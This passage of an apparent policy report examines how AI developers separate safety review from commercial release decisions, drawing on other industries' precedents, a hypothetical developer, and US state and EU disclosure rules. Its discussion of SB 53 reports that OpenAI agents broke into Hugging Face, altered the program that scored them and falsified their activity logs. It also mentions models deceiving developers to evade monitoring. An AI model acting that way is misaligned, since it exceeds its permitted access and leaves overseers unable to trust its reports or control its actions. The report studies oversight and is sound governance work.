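| Who can override | The chief executive or the board | Only the board, in writing | The board | A court, an appeal body or a minister |
| How it tends to fail | Safety concerns disappear into a compromise | Sales staff make promises before the model has passed | Directors hear a price for delay but none for the danger | It relies on the company for facts, or never uses its power |

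The table describes a sensible version of each design, and real companies mix them. At OpenAI, for instance, a separate group judges the risk, but the chief executive, who also negotiates large contracts, makes the decision.

A single committee is the quickest to run. If its members include both the engineer who knows that a filter is weak and the manager who knows which customers need it, they may agree within an hour to launch without the risky feature. But the members can mean different things by "risk". Ziosi and colleagues contrast two international standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations in general, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by how likely and how severe harm is. Under the ISO 31000 definition, losing a big customer is also a risk, and a committee can weigh it against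 the chance of a cyberattack on strangers. Once the committee has approved a launch, nobody can tell from the vote whether the safety staff thought the model was safe or thought the sales were worth the danger.

A safety gate separates safety review from commercial decisions because the reviewers reach a verdict before anyone has worked out what a delay would cost. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to a rocket launch, where a controller asks each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, even if the other stations aren't persuaded. A frontier developer can't leave every commercial decision until after the review, since it buys compute a year or more before it has a model to test. A workable gate would cover the terms for a particular model, such as its price, launch date and first partner, and would require every earlier contract to make delivery conditional on the model passing.

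Parallel committees avoid the delay of a gate, and each group learns early what the other is planning. But when they disagree, the commercial committee can tell the directors that a week's delay costs $7 million, while the safety reviewers can usually say only that a serious attack has become somewhat more likely. Directors who want to be reasonable will be tempted to compromise. Reviewers who lose two or three such disputes will probably stop raising them.

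Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes "release gate regulation", in which an outside regulator would decide whether a company could release a potentially high-risk model. The regulator would base its decision on evaluations by independent testers, such as government AI institutes. If the results weren't good enough, it could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Governments could make companies take part by reserving large supplies of advanced chips for those that submit to oversight.

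A company could also set up an outside board and bind itself by contract to obey it, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board*. But the board couldn't force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring it would be liability for breach of contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want external supervisors placed inside each developer, concede that a company facing a very costly stop might withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country.

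Even legal powers may go unused. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the Swiss financial regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023, and used many of its powers but never the strongest one.

### What happened in other industries

Governments have tried several of these arrangements elsewhere, often after a disaster or a scandal. Separating safety review from commercial decisions then tends to coincide with new rules, more money and a frightened industry, so the results are hard to interpret.

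From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. In 1961 it gave its regulatory staff their own director, who reported directly to the commissioners. This structure was much like parallel committees under one board, but the division that developed reactors still controlled the money for safety research. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified to doubts about emergency cooling systems. The commission had played down those doubts. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission with its own research office, and gave development to a separate agency.

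In March 1979, four years after the new regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that the regulator had kept some of the old promotional attitude. American reactors became safer in the 1980s and 1990s, but the evidence that the 1974 split caused this is weak, because by then the regulator had tightened its requirements for training operators and the industry had set up its own inspection institute, both in response to the accident. The accident is better evidence that old attitudes can survive a split, since many of the same people went on doing the same work at the new agency.

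More recently, Congress has worried that the nuclear regulator is too cautious. In 2024 it told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. A regulator has good reason to refuse approval too often if it is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for the electricity that plants produce.

A single US agency, the Minerals Management Service, used to lease the seabed to oil companies, collect the government's share of the revenue and inspect the rigs. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history. A month later, the Interior Secretary ordered the agency split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. All three were running by October 2011.

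This only partly separated leasing from safety, because both bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary. The national commission on the spill had wanted a more independent safety agency, with a director serving a fixed term. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The government had also suspended deepwater drilling for several months in 2010 and brought in stricter rules on well design, so either of these, rather than the reorganization, could explain any improvement in safety.

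The lack of another such disaster in the following decade is weak evidence that the reform worked. The old agency had one such disaster in 28 years. If that is roughly the true rate and the reform made no difference, the chance of a decade without one would still be about 70% (*e*<sup>−10/28</sup>).

Drug regulation comes closest to a working safety gate. In Britain, the medicines regulator, the MHRA, decides whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell, without considering its price. A separate body, NICE, advises whether the health service in England should pay for it. The two can publicly reach opposite conclusions, as they did on 22 August 2024, when the MHRA licensed the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab and NICE published draft guidance against paying for it because the benefit was too small to justify the cost.

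The government set up NICE in 1999 mainly to reduce local differences in which treatments patients could get. This moved many decisions from local health authorities to a national body. The arrangement shows that a large and profitable industry can operate when safety review is separate from decisions about price. It doesn't show that the separation makes drugs safer, because the safety regulator already ignored price before NICE existed. A company may plan its launch and discuss prices while the regulator is still reviewing the drug, but it generally can't market the drug without a licence.

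Deadlines may influence a regulator even if it ignores price. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which in return aims to finish its reviews by target dates. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs the agency approved shortly before these dates later had more safety problems than other drugs. The agency disputed the data. If the finding is right, keeping revenue figures from reviewers isn't enough to separate safety review from commercial decisions when the reviewers also have a deadline to meet.

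Aviation offers the clearest example of a failure to separate safety review from commercial decisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify new airliners, but it has long delegated much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. At Boeing, these employees acted for the FAA while Boeing paid and promoted them. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down.

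A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that 39% of the delegated employees who replied to a 2016 Boeing survey had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required simulator training for pilots. The contract gave Boeing a strong reason to play down the new software to the people who set the training requirements.

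Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties. But in February 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress found that Boeing's new arrangement still made retaliation possible, for instance through salaries.

Investigators of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes had emails, contracts and testimony, so they could trace in some detail how the separation between safety review and commercial decisions failed. There is no evidence of that quality from the other industries about how such a separation succeeds. Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes, though, because flying became much safer during decades when the FAA delegated a great deal of certification work to manufacturers.

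Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty precedents for their proposals, including the Boeing 737 MAX, and call the old mechanisms "principles, not proof". One of those precedents gives a useful test of whether a separation is real. When astronauts' lives depend on a piece of software, NASA has a separate team check it, with its own managers and budget. Boeing employed and paid its delegated staff itself. The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff had their own director but lacked the money for research.

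### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Most scholarly proposals for AI developers borrow from corporate governance, especially in banking. The three lines of defence model divides responsibility for risk inside a company, and *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies it to AI developers. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who also have to manage its risks. The second line, typically risk managers and lawyers, advises and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

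The model sets out who checks whom, but it doesn't by itself give anyone the power to stop a release. A company could therefore combine it with any of the four designs. With a safety gate, for example, the second line could run the gate, and the auditors could check whether the company really waits for a verdict before releasing an AI model.

The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of over 14,000 internal auditors, three quarters of those who knew the model said their organisations followed it, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. Critics of the model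 argue that the second line works too closely with profit-seekers, adopts their appetite for risk, and may not notice that it sees only what the first line shows it.

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that boards need internal auditors because directors work part-time and rely on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. An internal auditor can tell the board how far to trust a risk officer's report of how large a risk is. Auditors could find out which tests the developers skipped and sit in on meetings where staff interpret ambiguous results. They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, including any commitment to pause.

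Schuett acknowledged that internal auditors would delay model releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thought an internal audit might have added weeks or months. Executives also find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares what an internal audit team might examine. Auditing a model's behaviour gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it can delay a launch, and the results go out of date as attackers find new methods. Auditing the security and monitoring around the model is less disruptive. Auditing governance, including release gates and the controls on overrides, costs the least and stays valid longest. At Halyard, the imaginary developer, a governance auditor would ask whether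 any model had gone on sale before the reviewers signed off, who had overruled them, and whether the board had been told.

A yearly audit would often come too late. Gomez and colleagues cite a gap of roughly 110 days between major releases, so a company might launch three models between audits. They discuss more frequent checks and favour a chief auditor on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists and decides how much sensitive material each one sees.

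Few developers have promised this kind of separation. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve safety frameworks, and Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, with 50%, for committing to "independent internal audit". On board risk committees, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% each, and no other company scored above 25%.

### The rules of an ethics board

An ethics board, a group meant to promote ethical behaviour at a company, could serve as a safety review body. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier divide the design of such a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources.

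Much of the advice is about preventing the company from steering the review board after setting it up. The board should choose its own new members, since a company that fills every vacancy can gradually change the board's views. The company shouldn't be able to remove anyone over a decision it dislikes. It should fund the board indirectly and years in advance, as Meta does with its Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays several years' funding into a trust, which pays for the board.

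Schuett and colleagues also suggest that the company's directors should be able to overrule the ethics board only with the same voting majority as the board had. If eight of ten reviewers voted against releasing a model, 80% of the directors would have to vote for it. The closer the board was to unanimous, the harder its refusal would be to reverse, which seems a sensible way to treat experts who disagree.

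Procedural rules can decide whether a model is released. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum (the number of members who must attend) biases a board towards inaction. That bias works against release if the launch needs the board's approval, but favours release if the launch will go ahead unless the board objects.

A review board has little protection if the company can ignore or close it, as two cases show. Google shut its external AI council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. At Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, nine of eleven ethics board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting them. The resignations drew public attention but left only two members to review the company's plans.

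### Objections to a separate body

One objection is that separate reviewers lack context. Schuett and colleagues expect an external board to take longer to get information and to understand how a company works. Safeguards also depend on how the company plans to distribute the model, so withholding all commercial information from reviewers would make the review worse.

But the reviewers need only part of that information: who will use the model, on whose servers and with which filters. Halyard could describe the planned distribution to them without giving the price, the expected revenue or the penalty for late delivery. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that members could join research teams' meetings. That would give members context, although people who spend every week with a product team may come to share its hopes for the launch.

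Review could also become a formality. Staff fill in the forms, the reviewers approve them, and everyone assumes that somebody else has looked carefully. Schuett and colleagues note that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly once they can rely on a board. This has probably happened at many companies with impressive procedures, and setting up a new committee does not in itself prevent it.

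A company can at least check whether its safety review is working. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. This count is more informative than the number of releases stopped, which may be zero even when a committee works well. Internal auditors could also submit a deliberately weakened model without warning to see whether the reviewers catch it. Airports test their security screeners in a similar way, by sending people through with hidden dummy weapons.

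Separation may also encourage staff to hide problems. If bad results go to people who can stop a launch, engineers may run fewer tests or describe the results too favorably. Schuett expects some staff to resist internal audit for fear that it will find flaws in their work, especially if they could be personally liable for mistakes. The survey at Boeing suggests that keeping the reviewers inside the company doesn't solve this.

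Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of to the FAA, which can take away their licences. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. An AI developer could likewise keep the people who receive reports separate from those who judge performance and set pay. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also protect challengers by keeping their names out of the public record.

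Halyard could also give its reviewers direct access to the raw test logs, so that no engineer has to choose whether to pass on a bad result. The logs wouldn't include tests that nobody ran, so the company would still need auditors who ask why a test is missing.

### One model under two designs

Suppose Halyard is building a model called Kestrel, and a cloud company, Meridian, wants to sell it from 1 June. In March, Halyard's safety reviewers set a limit for the safeguards. Testers will make 200 attempts to get Kestrel's help with a cyberattack, and no more than four may succeed. On 4 May, 12 attempts succeed. The engineers expect to repair the safeguards by 22 May, and retesting will then take two weeks.

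| Date | Safety gate | Parallel committees |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Halyard tells Meridian that it can't discuss terms yet | Halyard agrees to deliver by 1 June and to pay $1 million for each day it is late |
| 4 May | Kestrel fails the test | Kestrel fails the test |
| 6 May | The reviewers send Kestrel back for repair | The reviewers oppose a launch, and the commercial committee proposes a limited one |
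| 20 May | The engineers are still working on the repair | The board allows a launch to 40 vetted customers |
| 1 June | Nobody outside Halyard has Kestrel | The 40 customers start using it on Meridian's servers |
| 5 June | The second test ends | The second test ends |
| If Kestrel passes | Talks with Meridian start on 8 June, and sales start on 20 July | General sales start on 8 June |
| If Kestrel fails | The engineers try again | Halyard asks Meridian to withdraw it, which may take until 5 July |

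Under both designs, Halyard's head of sales disputes the failed test. She argues that Meridian would first offer Kestrel to 40 companies it has vetted, none of which is likely to attack anyone. Under the safety gate design, the reviewers reply that Halyard has no agreement with Meridian and can't rely on its vetting. She may ask the board for a written override, but she can't show the directors a missed deadline.

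With parallel committees, she has a much better argument, because the contract exists and she can name the customers. Waiting for the second test and delivering on 8 June would cost $7 million. Meridian will accept the limited launch as delivery on time, so the directors can avoid the penalty and still feel that they have been careful. They approve the limited launch before anybody has tested the repaired safeguards.

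If Kestrel passes on 5 June, the parallel committees will have done better than the gate. Forty companies will have had a useful model since the start of the month, and everyone else will get it six weeks earlier than under the gate. If Kestrel fails, those 40 companies will have a model that Halyard's reviewers consider unsafe and that the gate would have kept on Halyard's own servers. The contract gives Meridian 30 days to remove the model.

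Kestrel could also pass the second test by luck. Suppose the repair only halves the share of attacks that succeed, from 6% to 3%, which is still above the 2% limit. Kestrel would then have a 28% chance of passing. If Halyard could run the test twice and keep the better result, the chance would rise to about 48%. The temptation to do this is probably greater with a safety gate, because nobody can sell anything until the model passes. The reviewers should therefore decide how many retests to allow and count all the results.

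A different delivery clause would have removed much of the pressure on the board. If Meridian had agreed to take Kestrel ten days after it passed review, rather than on 1 June, the directors would have had no penalty to avoid. They could have judged the limited launch on whether releasing Kestrel to 40 vetted customers was safe enough, given the reviewers' objection.

The safety gate also has a gap, because commercial talks can change the product after the reviewers have approved it. During the talks in June, Meridian might ask to let its customers fine-tune Kestrel, which can weaken the safeguards. The reviewers approved a model that customers couldn't alter, so Halyard would have to send the new version back to them, and the commercial committee would be negotiating with a safety verdict at stake after all.

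The best choice depends partly on what Halyard can undo. If it planned to publish Kestrel's weights, a mistake would be permanent, so it would be well worth taking six weeks to keep the deadline from influencing the review. If it only wanted to add 40 customers to a model that runs on its own servers and can be switched off in minutes, parallel committees would probably be good enough.

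## What each body should publish, and what the law requires

Whichever design Halyard chose, people outside the company could judge it only by what Halyard published. California has set a legal minimum for large developers since 1 January 2026. New York's minimum takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will phase in its own by 2028. The European Union has a code of practice that most leading developers have signed. These rules cover policies and test results fairly well, but they let a company withhold most of how it reached a release decision.

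### The legal minimum in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer reviews the evidence when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

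The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report, which can be part of a system card, summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's own framework, which is thousands of deaths.

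The developer must also summarise the "other steps taken" to follow its framework for that model. OpenAI's framework promises a review by the Safety Advisory Group, so the company arguably has to disclose whether the review took place, but SB 53 does not require it to disclose what the group recommended. If a company decides against releasing a model, it does not have to publish a report, so OpenAI could have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without explanation.

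Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office will publish yearly figures on incidents, with the companies' names removed.

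The definition of an incident is narrow, mostly covering deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already happened. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the agents also altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs, which might meet the definition. Outsiders can't learn from the state whether OpenAI filed a report.

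New York's law is nearly a copy of California's. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the amendments brought it closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter in a few places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and they must report on internal use at least quarterly unless the regulator agrees to a longer interval. A large developer can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of who owns the company.

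Illinois passed its law, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as largely similar to the other two laws, with the major addition of a compulsory yearly audit.

### The European code

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a straightforward way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

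Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a full report on each model that could pose systemic risk. They must explain why they consider the risk acceptable, what would make that judgment wrong, and how they decided to go ahead, including whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. European officials should therefore receive an account of the decision that no American state asks for.

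The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027, framework and audit in 2028 | Legal duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
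| Public documents | Framework, and a transparency report for each model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary |
| For officials only | Internal-use risks and incidents | The same | The same | Full framework and model reports |
| Must the company describe a redaction? | Yes, as far as the reason for it allows | Yes, as far as the reason for it allows | The audit report may carry "appropriate redactions" | No |
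| Who keeps the original? | The developer, for five years | The developer, for five years | The developer keeps the audit report while the model is in use, plus five years | The AI Office has the full version |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What a company may leave out

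California and New York have the same redaction rule. A developer may remove passages if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

This is a good rule because readers who know that something is missing can ask about it. If Halyard wrote that it had cut two paragraphs on the testers' methods because they would help attackers, an outside expert could judge whether that reason was plausible. But the expert would never see the paragraphs, and no official checks redactions before publication.

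The rule also has a large gap because it doesn't cover what a developer leaves out of the summaries that SB 53 requires. Halyard could omit the reviewers' worst result from its summary of Kestrel's tests, and it would have no redaction to describe. SB 53 also doesn't require any document to mention a contract that promised Kestrel to Meridian by 1 June, and securities law has its own rules for redacting contracts.

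A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk partly closes this gap. If Halyard wrote "our safety reviewers examined Kestrel before launch" when those reviewers had opposed the launch, the statement would be true but arguably misleading. Halyard could still defend it as a reasonable statement made in good faith, and the attorney general would first have to find out that the reviewers had objected.

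California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior with the power to act. It doesn't list journalists as recipients. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, but must withhold each report from any officer or director accused in it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this channel as an improvement that Illinois made on California's law, but SB 53 already requires it.

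### Audits and enforcement

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor must also assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the developer's safety duties. An auditor who assessed this thoroughly could find out whether the company's reviewers have any real power over a release. That finding would be more useful than most of what developers now publish about their governance.

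The audit requirement has two weaknesses. First, state officials receive only the redacted report, and the company keeps the unredacted one. Second, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements. A developer that promises very little in its framework could pass easily.

Davis Wright Tremaine noted in July 2026 that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and its AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, but neither bill would have required frontier developers to hire an auditor.

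In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. SB 53 may also matter in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because California law allows an unfair competition claim to rest on the breach of another statute.

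The penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in 2026 works out to $1 million about every eight minutes. If a developer were found to have broken its own framework, the reaction of customers and investors would probably hurt it more than the fine.

Making frameworks enforceable also gives developers a reason to write vague ones. If Halyard promises that no more than four of 200 attacks will succeed, a prosecutor can count the successful attacks, but a promise of "appropriate" safeguards can't be checked that way. A developer with two documents, as OpenAI has, can also make cautious commitments in the legal one and save more ambitious ones for the voluntary one. However, SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that a court might hold the company to both.

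### What developers publish about the decision

Developers describe the conditions of a release better than its other details, because customers would notice the conditions anyway. OpenAI, for example, announced which users would and would not get GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities.

The companies publish much less about who made the decision. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and found that neither model reached a High threshold. This finding about capability was easy to publish because it allowed an ordinary launch. OpenAI's two main posts on the much harder decision about GPT-6 Astra did not mention the group. Anthropic's 2025 system cards describe a procedure in which one team tests the model and another criticises the findings before the final decision. Readers learn which offices took part but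 rarely what they disagreed about.

Anthropic has come closest to publishing dissent. In October 2025 it released a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work, together with critiques by its own stress-testing team and by METR. Both reviewers broadly accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument. This shows that a company can publish its own employees' objections without obvious damage. However, Opus 4 had already been on sale for five months, so the critiques did not threaten to delay its launch.

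### What the transparency indexes measure

Two regular scorecards compare how open developers are. One of them, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the 2025 index had new indicators and new companies, which makes the fall harder to interpret. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute and how people use their models.

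The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* relies instead on a panel of outside experts, who read the public evidence and the companies' survey answers, then grade each company in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, received a D or slightly lower. These grades can reflect quality, which a checklist can't, but another panel might have graded differently.

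A developer could do well on either index and still tell the public nothing about a disputed launch. Most of the transparency index concerns how a company built its model and what happened after release, and governance is only one of six areas in the safety index. Halyard would gain little on either index by admitting that its reviewers had opposed Kestrel, and the resulting headlines would hurt it far more than a point or two would help. The indexes are useful for comparing companies' disclosure habits, but they give companies little reason to disclose embarrassing facts.

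### A decision record and a map of powers

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that developers publish information about their release decisions. They say any developer could start doing this on its own "next week", without slowing its work or revealing what its models can do. They also want outside supervisors who can stop a release, but they treat that as a later step that needs a contract or a law.

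The first document is a decision record, which the company completes before it acts and updates later with the outcome. It covers who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. An independent supervisor reads the full record. The public gets a summary of whether there was a challenge, who was responsible for the decision and how it turned out. The summary names anyone who overrode a warning, but not the challengers.

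Halyard's board approved a limited launch of Kestrel to 40 customers over the reviewers' objection. In this case, the supervisor would read that 12 of 200 attacks had succeeded, against a limit of four, and that Meridian had 30 days to remove the model. The public would learn that Halyard had launched despite a challenge, and which director was accountable for the launch. That is more than OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra. But readers told only that someone challenged the decision can't tell a quibble about wording from a warning about cyberattacks. The public summary should include a sentence on what the challenge was about, unless that sentence would help an attacker.

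The researchers propose that the company name a person even when a committee decides, so that an individual remains responsible. They acknowledge that this can backfire. Surgeons judged on their patients' death rates may refuse the sickest patients, and an executive who expects to be blamed for any bad outcome may choose whatever is easiest to defend. The researchers therefore suggest judging how the person made the decision, given the information available at the time, instead of the outcome. They concede that this would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

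A record can also be useless. If an executive can ignore a warning without giving a reason and face no consequences, the researchers write, "the name is decoration". A company could log objections after it has already decided. The record would then show that somebody listened, but not that the objections could have changed the decision.

The same record would cover AI agents that a company leaves running. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose and a date when it stops unless the owner renews it. This would help with internal use, where the least information is public.

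The second document is a map of who holds each power, who can override them and which body must be told about the override. Outsiders can already draw the part of OpenAI's map from the Safety Advisory Group to the board, but they don't know who approves a compute contract or who is told when the chief executive rejects the group's advice. A map would cost a company almost nothing. Its main drawback, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it also shows people where to apply pressure.

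To keep companies from answering with reassuring prose, Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept an answer only if it contains a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested. They would also accept an admission that the company has done neither. An answer such as "We have not yet stopped anything" would therefore pass, while Zico Kolter's refusal to say whether OpenAI's committee had ever halted a release would fail.

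### Two clocks

The third proposal is to publish two numbers for each new generation of models. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents it decided in advance. If time to build keeps shrinking and time to check doesn't, the company will eventually build models faster than an independent team can check them.

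Neither number measures safety, because a review's length doesn't show how good it is. Rosenbacke and colleagues see no reason in principle why checking should take less time than training. They care more about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on its next model before dealing with the serious questions about the last one. They therefore also want each developer to publish a rule for what it must finish checking before it takes the next step.

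Even people with full access can be slow to understand what has happened. The researchers point out that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

The researchers expect companies to manipulate both clocks "from the day they matter". Suppose Halyard has promised to finish its full review of Kestrel before it trains a successor. It starts training the successor on 1 September, finishes the review on 11 October, and has the new model ready on 28 February.

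| | Honest clock | Late clock |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts, according to Halyard | 1 September | 16 October |
| Time to build | 180 days | 135 days |
| Did Halyard wait for the review? | No, it started 40 days early | Apparently yes |

Halyard hides the broken promise by calling the first six weeks of training an experiment and counting build time only from the end of them. But the later start date makes the company look worse when its building time is compared with its checking time. If checking the new model takes 150 days, counting from the actual start of training shows that Halyard takes longer to build a model than to check it, while counting from the later date shows the reverse. A developer that wanted to improve this comparison would instead count months of preparation as building, or declare the review finished before its reviewers understood the model.

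A developer can therefore easily skew a single pair of numbers in its favor. Dates for each stage of training would be much harder to skew, and the researchers want the supervisor to keep the raw logs and publish any change in the counting rules. Until such a supervisor exists, the developer would record its own timing, and outsiders would mostly have to trust it.

There is no evidence yet that any of this works. The researchers admit that the theories they draw on don't show that it does, and three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. The map and the record still seem worth having, since they would take little effort to produce and would let outsiders answer questions they can't answer now. The clocks are a weaker idea until someone independent keeps them.

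### Whether publishing dissent silences reviewers

Reviewers may hold back an objection if they know the public will read about it, and there is some evidence for this from the Federal Reserve. In 1993, members of the committee that sets American interest rates learned that the Fed would publish full transcripts of their meetings, which it now does after about five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) also found more conformity, but found that members did more to inform the discussion as well. Its estimates suggested that the second effect was larger.

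The comparison is imperfect. Members of the interest-rate committee are prominent officials, and the Fed's governors have long fixed terms. A safety reviewer at an AI company usually works for the person who wants to release the model, and so may face more pressure to stay quiet.

Even without publication, the chief executive knows which reviewers objected, and he can punish them today without anyone outside noticing. Once the public knows that there was an objection, dismissing a reviewer a month later looks suspicious. Some publicity therefore probably protects a reviewer who mainly fears the chief executive.

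The more serious danger is that publication would lead managers to press harder for a unanimous recommendation, because a public objection, unlike a private one, might spoil a launch or lower the share price. The real argument would then move into conversations that nobody records. To make this harder, each reviewer could write down a view before the group meets, and internal auditors could compare those notes with the final recommendation.

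Some reviewers might object too often, because an objection on the record protects them if something goes wrong. Readers would soon ignore a panel that opposed every release. Publishing a yearly count of how many decisions changed after a challenge would help readers judge whether the objections had substance.

The company could publish the group's recommendation on the day of release and the substance of any objections six months later, when the commercial stakes are lower and the engineers have had time to fix the problems raised. It never needs to name the objectors, although with only three people on the panel, colleagues will guess who they are. The Fed similarly announces its vote at once and publishes the discussion years later. But it also names the members who voted against, which would be too much to ask of junior staff.

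Keeping objections from the public also does harm. A reviewer who believes a launch is dangerous and has lost the argument inside the company can then only give in, resign or leak. An official record lets that reviewer register the objection without resigning or leaking.

### What each body should publish

The laws place duties on the developer as a whole, but the table assigns each item to the body best placed to answer for it. "Supervisor" means an independent outsider of the kind Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. Until one exists, the board's safety committee would have to fill that role. "Required" means the law demands the item, "practised" means at least one leading developer does it, and "proposed" means it has been suggested but not yet put into practice.

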